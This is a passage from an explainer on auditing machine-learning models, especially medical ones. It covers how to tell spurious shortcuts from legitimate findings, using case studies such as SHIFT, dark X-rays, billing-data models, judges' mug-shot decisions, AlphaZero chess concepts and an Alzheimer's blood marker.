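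Samuel Marks and colleagues used these features to remove shortcuts in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their procedure, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on top of a language model, using the data available.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
3. Have a person read the passages that activate each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
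4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer with those features switched off.

The test of SHIFT used short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could do equally well by learning gender or profession. On balanced test data, the original classifier identified the profession only about 62% of the time. After a person removed features that concerned gender, accuracy rose to about 88%. Retraining raised it to about 93%, roughly what a classifier trained on balanced data achieved. SHIFT's main attraction is that it needed no balanced data, because hospitals often have no records in which a shortcut and the real signal differ.

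The researchers made the judgements themselves, and almost anyone can see that a pronoun is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. Medical features would be harder to judge. Sex is a poor reason to call someone a nurse, but it is reasonable to consider it when estimating the risk of anaemia, so the person in step 3 would need to know the disease and how the hospital intended to use the model.

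Later results have been mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on these features did not consistently beat simpler methods, even with scarce or noisy data. The same year, a Google DeepMind team reported that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, and made research on the autoencoders a lower priority. In response to such results, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the method is still useful for finding concepts that were not specified in advance. If they are right, it still suits audits, where the most important shortcut is often one nobody thought to test for.

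### Mislabelled features

SHIFT depends on the reviewer in step 3 understanding each feature correctly, and a convincing label can be wrong. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 passages and the reviewer reads the 20 with the strongest activation. If all 20 contain "she" or "her", the reviewer will call it a female-pronoun feature and remove it. But if many of the other 9,980 are about patient care, the reviewer has also removed information the classifier legitimately needs.

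A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on particular words, such as "short", because a more specific feature had taken over that information. Someone who removed the general feature would believe they had removed the concept, but the model could still use it for those words.

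Good label scores offer little reassurance. Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). Automated tests of how well a label fits its feature gave results similar to those for trained models. As with the saliency maps that survived randomisation, a readable feature may reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned.

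Reviewers should see passages that activate the feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and use its label to predict which new passages will activate it. The auditors can then switch the feature off and check whether the effect matches the label. If switching off a feature labeled "female pronouns" changes the model's prediction for a biography that contains no pronouns, the reviewer approved the removal of something other than what the label described.

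## Deciding whether a disagreement is spurious or legitimate

Auditors can investigate a disagreement, such as a risk curve that falls where doctors expected it to rise or a heat map centred on the edge of a film, by listing its possible causes and then looking for tests whose results would differ depending on the cause. This is more useful than asking the experts again, which will not settle many disagreements because they have already given their opinion.

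### Ruling out a faulty or misread explanation

Some disagreements disappear because the model never did what the explanation showed. The checks in "Choosing an explanation and testing whether it is faithful" apply to an explanation as a whole, so a disputed finding is worth checking separately. One option is to retrain the model several times and see whether the finding reappears.

*XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often claims about a model's reasoning reappear in newly trained models and new people. The researchers trained models to estimate people's ages from brain scans and extracted claims about which connections between brain regions raised or lowered the estimate. On average, 11% of the claims from a single training run reappeared, compared with 45% of the 32 claims on which at least four of five runs agreed. The researchers then slightly increased and decreased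 each connection, dropped three of the 32 claims because the predictions did not reliably move as claimed, and reported a rate of 65% for the remaining 29. Dropping three claims could have raised the rate from 45% to about 50% at most, so something else must have contributed to the 65% figure, but the low rate for single runs is clear enough.

A finding that does not recur in other models may still be true of the one a hospital has installed. Auditors can use the intervention check on that model by changing the disputed feature in real cases. If the prediction doesn't change as the explanation implies, they can dismiss the disagreement as spurious.

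The expert may also have misread a faithful explanation, as some clinicians probably did with the 12-hour rule for children's breathing tubes. To find out, the auditors can describe two patients who differ only in the disputed feature and ask the expert which one the *model* will rate as higher risk. An expert who gets this wrong was objecting to something the model does not do. The auditors should also confirm that the expert's objection concerned the same patients, care and outcome as the model's prediction.

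### Testing the possible causes

If the explanation holds up, the model really does use the feature in the disputed way. The table lists what might be behind that.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoded or missing data | Trace a sample of disputed cases back to the original notes, correct the values and retrain | The pattern goes away, or it shifts when the team fills the gaps with a different number |
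| Image acquisition | Change only the brightness, colour or marker in real images, and separately compare images from the same equipment | The edit changes the prediction, but the property does not predict disease on any one type of equipment |
| Selection of cases | Look for the pattern in people whom the selection left out | The pattern is absent or reversed once they are included |
| A confounder | Compare cases with and without the feature at each level of the suspected factor | The difference shrinks to almost nothing at every level |
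| Treatment, or clinicians' own decisions | Compare patients who had the same care, ideally where chance or local policy determined it | The pattern weakens or reverses |
| Expert misjudgement | Compare the experts' expectation with independent data on the same kind of patients, care and outcome | The data contradict the expectation and match the model |
| A real relationship that nobody knew of | Write the claim down and test it on new data from elsewhere | The pattern returns at a similar size, and none of the other causes explains it |

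Selection is easy to overlook because the data don't include the people who were left out. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have diabetes and 100 have a chest infection. The conditions are unrelated, so 10 people have both. The hospital admits everyone with either condition, 190 people in all. In its records, 10% of patients with diabetes have a chest infection, compared with 100% of those without. A model trained on these records would learn that diabetes protects against chest infections, and nothing in the records would contradict this. Family doctors' records would reveal the error because they cover the whole town, where the infection rate is 10% with or without diabetes.

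Auditors may need to keep looking after they find one cause. If adjusting for a confounder halves a difference, the other half still needs explaining. One cause can also explain several disagreements, as breathing tubes did in the intensive-care records, so the auditors should check each confirmed cause against the other disagreements on the list.

A conclusion that the experts were wrong needs its own evidence. Ruling out other causes is not enough, because the tests cover only the causes that somebody thought of. Developers also have an obvious reason to prefer blaming the experts. Independent data can provide the evidence only if they don't share the original data's distortions. If a second hospital follows the same treatment guidelines as the first, its records will contain the same treatment effects, so a match between the two would not show that the experts were wrong about the disease.

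Often no test can settle whether a disagreement is spurious or legitimate, because the hospital never recorded the suspected factor or too few patients had the feature. The auditors should then record the disagreement as "undecided" and note which causes they have excluded and what data would decide between the others. Without this option, reviewers will tend to put unclear cases in whichever class suits them, and later readers won't be able to tell guesses from results.

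### A constructed example: dark X-rays

In a hypothetical example, a model that detects lung disease gives higher scores to dark chest X-rays. A radiologist objects that an X-ray's darkness depends mostly on the equipment and its settings. The auditors suspect that portable machines explain the pattern, as did the panel that reviewed a real X-ray classifier.

Their dataset has 1,000 portable X-rays, of which 40% show disease, and 1,000 from fixed machines, of which 10% do. Of the portable images, 800 are dark, compared with 200 of the fixed ones. The auditors count the diseased patients in each group:

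| | Dark images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 320 of 800 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Fixed | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Both together | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

Overall, disease is more than twice as common in dark images. Within either type of machine, exposure makes no difference. The gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the mix of machines:

dark images: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

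other images: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

So the association between exposure and disease is spurious for diagnosis. To confirm that the model uses exposure itself, the auditors can darken the fixed images with software and see whether the model's scores rise. The audit of skin-cancer classifiers used a similar test for colour.

The mistake could lead to large errors elsewhere. Another clinic's fixed machines might produce only dark images. If 100 of its next 1,000 patients had the disease, a model that relied on exposure alone would give all 1,000 a 34% chance of disease and so predict 340 cases.

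Suppose instead that the difference had persisted within each type of machine, with disease in 45% of dark portable images and 20% of other portable images, and in 18% of dark fixed images and 8% of other fixed images. Machine type could not then explain the whole association, and the auditors would still have to ask why darker images showed disease more often. Staff might have used different settings for frailer patients, which would be another confounder. Or the disease might be emphysema, which traps air in the lungs and makes them look darker on a film, so darkness would be a legitimate signal. Comparing the darkness of the lungs with that of the rest of the film would help to distinguish these explanations.

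The size of the dataset also matters. With 2,000 images, the 95% margin of error on the difference between dark and other images is about 8 percentage points for portable machines and 5 for fixed ones, so the auditors can rule out a gap close to the original 18 points. With 200 images in the same proportions, the margins would be about 24 and 15 points. The auditors could then measure a difference of zero even if the real difference were 10 points, so they should enter "undecided". A common mistake is to divide a small dataset into groups, find no statistically significant difference in any of them, and conclude that the difference has gone.

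Machine type predicts disease well, so the developers might now suggest giving it to the model directly. This would also give the model the staff's existing judgment of how sick the patient is, because staff choose portable machines for sicker patients.

### Models that learn from clinicians' actions

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well a model could make predictions from clinicians' actions alone. They used hospital billing data, which list the tests, drugs and services that patients received but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. For example, the data show that a doctor ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not whether the test found any.

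The team trained and tested models on 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals, using the first day's charges together with basic facts about the patient and the admission. It compared their AUCs with those of a published benchmark that used full medical records from two hospitals:

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
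| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call these results close. That seems generous for predictions of death, where the billing model ranked pairs of patients wrongly 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the benchmark. But the comparison favored the benchmark, which had a full 24 hours of data and was tuned separately for each hospital. The billing models had no data after midnight on the first day, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of information.

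The comparison shows that a model can score well without any direct measurement of the patient's body. Developers who claim their model adds to a doctor's judgement should therefore have to show that it beats a model trained only on doctors' actions, preferably on the same patients. The comparison does not prove that models with full records rely on those actions, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways.

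Auditors can look at cases where the order for a test suggests high risk but the result suggests low risk. Suppose 12% of patients who have a troponin test die, but only 3% of those whose result is normal (again, invented numbers). If the model still predicts about 12% for patients with a normal result, it has learned to use the doctor's suspicion but not the test result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe what could follow. The doctor rules out the disease, but the model still shows a high risk, so the doctor orders more tests to find out why. The doctor wouldn't have ordered these tests without the model, so the new records no longer resemble the ones the model learned from.

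The timing of a test can be as informative as its result. The team cites research on white blood cell counts in which patients with abnormal counts were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual times. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient. An expert would object to a model in which "normal" counts raise the risk, and would be right about the biology, but the pattern in the data is real.

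Clinicians' habits also differ between hospitals, so a model that depends on them may fail at another hospital even though the disease is the same. The meaning of a clinician's action also varies with the diagnosis, which may be why a model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the general model did.

### Why legitimacy depends on use

Administrators could use a billing model to estimate how many seriously ill patients the hospital will have tomorrow and how many nurses it will need. It doesn't matter here that the model has picked up the doctors' suspicions, because the doctors will continue to have them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend this kind of use, along with forecasts for whole groups of patients. But the same pattern is spurious if a doctor wants help deciding whether one patient needs a scan, because the prediction mostly reflects what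 she already thinks.

Auditors can check whether acting on a model's prediction would change what made it accurate. A staffing forecast leaves patients' treatment much as it was, but a treatment decision can change it, which is why the asthma pattern suited an insurer but endangered patients. Accuracy on past records doesn't show what happens when treatment changes, so to use a pattern for choosing treatment, auditors need evidence from a randomised trial or a careful comparison of similar patients who received different care.

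Other patterns hold generally but are still an unacceptable basis for a decision. The billing models' basic facts included race, marital status and type of insurance. Suppose a hospital has a limited number of follow-up visits and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted chance of readmission. Uninsured patients might come back less often because they cannot afford to. A model would correctly predict this, and the hospital would then give fewer visits to people who already get too little care.

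That pattern is spurious under the definition used here because it should not count, and no further data would make it acceptable for allocating visits. A written rule about which grounds are permitted settles such a case, ideally one that the hospital adopted before the audit. Clinicians should write the rule with patients and lawyers, who have at least as good a claim to judge what is fair. Once the rule exists, the auditors can test whether predictions differ between insured and uninsured patients with the same medical needs. Deleting the insurance column is not enough, because the model may be able to infer insurance from other inputs.

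Auditors should record the model's intended use beside each classification, because whether a disagreement is spurious depends on that use. A hospital that later uses the model for something else has to classify the disagreements again.

### Checking a claim against the literature

Published research can help decide whether the model or the experts are right, but it is easy to bias the search. Someone who looks for studies showing that a brain connection strengthens with age will probably find one, even if most of the evidence is against it. Qiao and colleagues' system, XAI-Refine, avoids this bias by hiding the model's answer from the search.

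The system works on functional MRI scans from 613 people, which show how closely the activity of 81 brain regions rises and falls together. It handles each claim as follows:

1. Check that the claim recurs across training runs and correctly describes the model's behaviour.
2. Turn it into a neutral question. If the model links a connection pattern in the hippocampus to greater age among people aged 60 to 80, the question asks how that pattern changes with age in similar people, without giving the direction.
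3. Search for papers, confirm that they exist and contain the cited passage, and note which people, brain regions and measurements they cover.
4. Record whether the evidence supports a direction, supports the absence of an effect, is mixed, is insufficient, or is unavailable.
5. Compare the evidence with the model's claim, but only where both concern the same kind of people and measurement.

If the model and the evidence conflict, the system calculates the smallest change to the model that would remove the conflict. Suppose the model has a slope of r = +0.12 and the evidence supports a slope of zero or less. The new target slope is min(r, 0), which is 0. The system does not copy a negative slope from a paper, because the paper may have used a different measurement scale.

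To evaluate the literature checks, one reviewer examined 37 claims in two stages. In the first, the reviewer saw only the neutral question and extracts from the papers, then judged what the evidence supported and whether it justified a precise conclusion. The reviewer had to save these judgements before seeing the model's claim and the proposed change in the second stage. This order guards against hindsight bias, and auditors can use it for any disagreement. For the dark X-rays, they would ask a radiologist how exposure relates to disease on films from one type of machine before telling the radiologist what the model had learned.

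The reviewer found the evidence insufficient for 26 of the 37 claims and advised against a precise conclusion for 28. The system agreed with the reviewer on whether to withhold a conclusion for 33 claims. It was worse at judging how broadly the evidence applied. In 12 cases it classified papers as supporting a claim about a family of related connections, but the reviewer agreed in only four, because several of the papers concerned much broader brain networks. The reviewer also rejected five proposed changes to the model, all of which went beyond the evidence. One would have required every individual to follow the average direction of ageing in a group.

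Qiao and colleagues chose the 37 records to cover each of the system's own evidence categories, not at random, and only one person reviewed them, so these numbers are not general error rates. The team also tested a version whose questions revealed the model's conclusion. The final model's average error rose from 4.38 to 4.68 years, the largest rise among the seven changes they tested. But every change raised the error, so this is only modest evidence that hiding the answer matters.

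The 26 insufficient verdicts are a warning against treating silence in the literature as proof of error. An auditor who did so would have rejected 70% of these claims, including any that were true and new. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how little silence proves. Suppose an auditor thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is an 80% chance that nobody has published on it, and if it is false, a 95% chance. Finding no papers should lower the auditor's estimate only slightly:

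0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

A good study that looked for the effect and did not find it is quite different from a failed search. If such a study had a 20% chance of missing a real effect and a 95% chance of finding nothing when there was no effect, the estimate would fall to about 17%. In XAI-Refine, a verified null result can limit how large an effect the model may use, whereas a failed search leaves the model unchanged.

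Agreement with the literature does not prove that a claim is true, because published studies may draw on the same hospitals, treatment habits or mistaken assumptions as the experts. If the literature agrees with the experts for one of these reasons, it adds little evidence beyond their opinion.

### What to do with each kind of disagreement

If the explanation was wrong, the auditors should get a better one and leave the model unchanged. The repair for a spurious disagreement depends on its cause. If values were miscoded, the team can correct them at the source and retrain. If the cause is an acquisition effect or a confounder, the team can collect data in which the feature is no longer correlated with the disease, or limit the model to the equipment on which it was tested. A model with a selection problem should be used only for the kind of patients in its training data. A model whose predictions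 reflect the effects of treatment can still forecast outcomes under usual care, but it should not guide treatment unless an expert edits the relevant term and someone tests the result.

When a disagreement is legitimate, the auditors update the expert reference with a dated entry and tell the clinicians who use the model. If the relationship is new to everyone, it needs the stronger tests in "Confirming that the model found something experts did not know" before anyone changes a patient's care because of it.

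When auditors can't tell whether a disagreement is spurious or legitimate, the response should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A hospital might keep using the model but have a doctor check every case in which the disputed feature changes the decision. If a mistake could kill someone, holding the model back until the missing data arrive is reasonable. Either way, the auditors should name who will revisit the question and when.

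### Retraining on an expert's corrections

An expert can edit a single rule or curve in a glass-box model but not in most neural networks, so researchers have tried retraining networks with a penalty for using whatever the expert has marked as irrelevant. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied this to a sugar beet disease called Cercospora leaf spot in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020). They used a camera that records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one to photograph small discs of healthy and infected leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. A network distinguished healthy from infected samples with a balanced accuracy of 99%, which was suspiciously high for a difficult task.

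Heat maps showed that the network identified infected samples mainly from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar did reflect light differently in the two groups, so the signal was real in that laboratory, but it would be useless in a field, where beet does not grow on agar.

A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, and the team converted this judgement into a mask for every image. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the retrained network minimised

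prediction error + λ Σ (A·g)²,

where g measures how sensitive the prediction is to one region of the network's last convolutional layer, A is 1 if the region is background and 0 if it is leaf, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can still use the background, but it pays for doing so.

Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%, as one would expect when a network gives up a useful shortcut. The team had no images without the shortcut, so it replaced the background of the test images with average values:

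| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with its own average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

On the last set, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The corrected network focused on the leaf and often on the disease spots. The method did not work fully on ordinary colour images, where no setting the team tried made the network ignore the background. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on faithful explanations and correct feedback, and that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons.

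Two years later, an overlapping team (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. The best methods worked very well on simple images with a planted patch that gave away the label. On small pictures of clothing, the patch had cut test accuracy from 89% to 58%, and the best method restored it to 89%. On real photographs of skin, none of the six improved on the uncorrected model's 88%.

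The corrections also appeared more effective when measured with the explanation method used to make them. On the skin images, one correction method penalised the network whenever its GradCAM heat map highlighted a known artefact. After retraining, a score for how strongly the map highlighted the artefact fell from 35% to 1%. With LIME, which wasn't used in training, the score fell only from 64% to 35%. An auditor who checked the correction with GradCAM alone would have thought the problem was almost entirely fixed.

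Friedrich and colleagues then replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones. On images of digits, a method called CDEP gained 18.2 percentage points of accuracy with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so the correctness of the masks made almost no difference. Another method, RBR, gained 20 points with correct masks but lost 22 with arbitrary ones, so a mistaken expert could greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

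The brain-age study had a similar control. XAI-Refine reduced the average error from 4.54 years to 4.38, while constraints aimed at random targets reduced it to 4.46, about half the improvement. Extra constraints can apparently help a model whether or not they are scientifically right. A team that retrains on expert corrections should therefore also retrain on random ones, and credit the experts only with the improvement beyond what the random corrections achieve.

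### Repeating the audit after a repair

After Friedrich and colleagues penalised a skin-image network for using coloured patches, its heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a shortcut the team had not known about. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports the same problem in language models, citing work by Li and colleagues in which reducing one shortcut increased a model's dependence on others. Retraining still rewards any signal that predicts the label, so if a penalty blocks the easiest signal, the network may learn the next easiest instead of the one the expert had in mind.

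The second audit should use a different explanation method from the one used in the repair, and test directly whether changing the old shortcut still changes the prediction. It should also cover the parts of the model that the experts had accepted, because retraining can alter those too. Qiao and colleagues re-examined their model after each update and kept the update only if accuracy held up, the disputed behaviour moved in the intended direction, and other behaviour did not change too much. They also left earlier corrections in place during later rounds so the model would not return to its old behaviour.

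They ran nine rounds and kept the model from the sixth, because the last three did not improve results on validation data. Their stopping rules also distinguish a model that fits all the applicable evidence from one that still has disagreements the available evidence can't resolve. If an audit stops for lack of evidence, its undecided entries should carry over to the next audit.

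## Confirming that the model found something experts did not know

A disagreement can survive every test for faulty data, confounders and treatment effects and still be only a pattern that nobody has explained away. Before auditors call it a discovery, they need positive evidence. Five requirements seem reasonable:

1. Experts can name the pattern, in words precise enough for someone else to look for it.
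2. People can measure it without running the model.
3. It predicts the outcome in data that played no part in training the model or choosing the hypothesis.
4. Neither confounders nor anything experts already knew accounts for it.
5. Ideally, changing the pattern changes the outcome.

Measuring the pattern also tests whether its name is accurate. If experts call a pattern "pale eyelids", other people can rate eyelids for paleness, and their ratings should track the model's predictions. Lang and colleagues did not run such a test on the pale eyelids that StylEx linked to high blood sugar, and left the link as a hypothesis. An intervention matters a great deal if someone wants to treat the pattern itself, but less if doctors only want a diagnosis, because a blood marker can reveal a disease without causing it.

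### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Patients from disadvantaged groups report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that this led some people to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress.

In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. A network trained on radiologists' grades instead would have missed whatever the radiologists missed.

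The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. If the gap were 10 points on a pain scale, it would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 among patients with the same network score. The X-rays therefore seem to contain information about pain that the grade leaves out.

A network could also shrink the gap without finding anything painful in the knee, if it recognised a patient's race from the X-ray and had learned which patients report more pain. Networks can sometimes recognise race from X-rays, as the chest classifier that Lang and colleagues examined did. To exclude this explanation, which the 43% alone can't do, researchers can compare patients of the same race or one patient's two knees.

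Stanford HAI writes that the team set out to answer the question about stress definitively, but more than half of the gap remained. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) also point out, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, that the study could not isolate the defects the network had detected. A radiologist who reads the study therefore learns that the grade misses something, but not what to look for.

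### What judges respond to in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to go further in a study of American courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers used 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed a little under a quarter of defendants. Their model predicted the judge's decision rather than the defendant's behavior.

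A network that saw only the mug shot reached an AUC of 0.625, and a model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face alone supplied

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictive signal. Measured by R², the share was about 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose faces scored highest 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter whose faces scored lowest.

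The network's prediction might have reflected only known factors, so the researchers controlled for age, gender, race and skin tone, and for four impressions that psychologists had already studied: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Because this list might have left something out, they also paid people to guess which of two defendants, matched on gender, race and age, a judge had jailed. The guesses were a proxy for whatever people can sense in a face, even if they can't describe it. People guessed right only 51.4% of the time. With all these controls, the coefficient on the network's prediction fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

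To find out what the network had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an image generator that could morph a face until its predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They left the interpretation to people recruited online, who looked at pairs of morphs, guessed which face the network rated more likely to be jailed, and learned after each guess whether they were right. The participants' accuracy rose from a little above 50% to nearly 70%. When the participants then put the difference into their own words, a sizable share independently described the same thing, which the researchers call being "well-groomed".

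A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new morphs that held grooming constant, and participants named a second feature, a wide or heavy face. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the quarters with the heaviest and least heavy faces. By comparison, the rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by 4.8 points.

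The new-data test was unusually strict because the researchers set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings were similar in those cases, 4,759 of which came from a later six-month period. All the cases came from the same county, though, so the test provides little evidence about judges elsewhere.

Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not recognised either feature. This is good evidence that both were new to people who work in the courts, although the judges might have known more.

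Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which participants acted as judges. Each participant saw criminal records beside faces that the researchers had randomly morphed to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy. Random assignment rules out most other explanations for these participants' choices, but they were not real judges, and a morph that makes a face look better groomed may also change other features. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the causal effect on real judges for later work.

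A real pattern in judges' decisions can still be a bad reason to jail someone. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, rearrest risk would have to rise by 1.14 for each one-unit rise in the network's score. Among released defendants, it rose by 0.61. Nobody can observe rearrests among people in jail, but the relationship there would have to be almost five times as strong to make up the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. A court could use this finding to examine its own decisions, but the same pattern would be spurious in a tool that recommended jail.

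### Teaching chess ideas to grandmasters

Chess makes it easier to check a supposed discovery, because programs play far better than people and can supply the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023 preprint, published in 2025).

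They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction v in the network's internal activity. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The software looked for the simplest v (the one with the smallest sum of absolute values) for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. The direction then stands for something that the preferred continuation had more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

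Most of these directions were of little use, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and tested whether it then chose the full version's moves in unseen positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of those that remained, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

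Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only four puzzles per concept at each stage, for three or four concepts, so these percentages probably represent 13 correct out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 after. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group. Some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the last round, or from getting used to AlphaZero's style, which puts less weight on material than people do. When Schut and colleagues trained the weaker network, they compared the concept positions with random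 positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of players who studied random positions would have provided the same control.

It is also unclear how new the concepts were. The second filter shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a strong player may know an idea and avoid it because it is hard to carry out in a game. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people already play this way, and think the new part may be a queen sacrifice that the weakness makes possible later. The grandmasters did call some of the ideas new or unnatural, which is probably better evidence of novelty than the filter.

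The concepts had no agreed names. The team described the one behind the bishop move as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with some tactics added, but that description could fit a lot of good chess. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so people can apparently learn something of a concept from examples before anyone can describe it precisely.

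### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

A case from January 2026 has the opposite strengths. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes work on Pleiades, Prima Mente's model that reads DNA fragments released into the blood by dying cells. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build an Alzheimer's classifier with data from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

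Goodfire, which specialises in the internals of AI models, expected the classifier to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to find nine internal features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had explored it systematically for Alzheimer's.

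Fragment length can be measured directly, so Goodfire could test it without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It resampled the 81 people 100 times, kept the 11 candidates that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples, and put them into a logistic regression. It then tested the regression on 25 people from another group of patients and controls, and did the same for two kinds of marker that researchers had proposed earlier.

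| Information used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is promising, but its interval ranges from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. It also overlaps heavily with the other two intervals, so the evidence that length generalises better than the older markers is weak. Resampling the same 81 people helps account for a few unusual patients, but not for a fault that affects the whole group.

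Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or may only reflect how the data were collected. For example, the time a blood sample waits before processing can change the mix of fragment lengths. The results from the new group are some evidence against such an artefact, although the group came from OPTIMA, which was also an Oxford study. The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it does not detect brain disease in general. But a classifier that relied on an artefact peculiar to the Oxford samples would also have failed on the Parkinson's data, so this result does not rule one out.

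All of this evidence comes from the companies that built and examined the model. Goodfire's report calls the work an early proof of concept and says that validation in larger groups was under way. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page makes a much stronger claim, calling the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The report supports a good hypothesis but does not yet establish a marker. To confirm the result independently, another laboratory would need to fix the 11 measures in advance and apply them to several hundred new people, handling patients' and controls' blood identically.

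### How far each finding got

| Requirement | Knee pain | Judges | Chess | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can name it | No | Yes, though lay people supplied the names | Only loosely | Yes |
| People can measure it without the model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It predicts in new data | No named pattern to test | Yes, in the same county | Players improved on new puzzles | Weakly, in 25 people |
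| Known explanations do not account for it | Goes beyond the standard grade | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| An intervention supports it | No | In an experiment with people who were not judges | Teaching helped, but with no comparison group | No |

### The objection that experts can explain anything

Someone could accept all these results and still doubt the names given to the patterns. Experts who are shown an unfamiliar pattern and told that it predicts a disease will usually come up with a mechanism. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the ink blots in which people see what is already on their minds. If the researchers had interpreted their own morphs, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from them.

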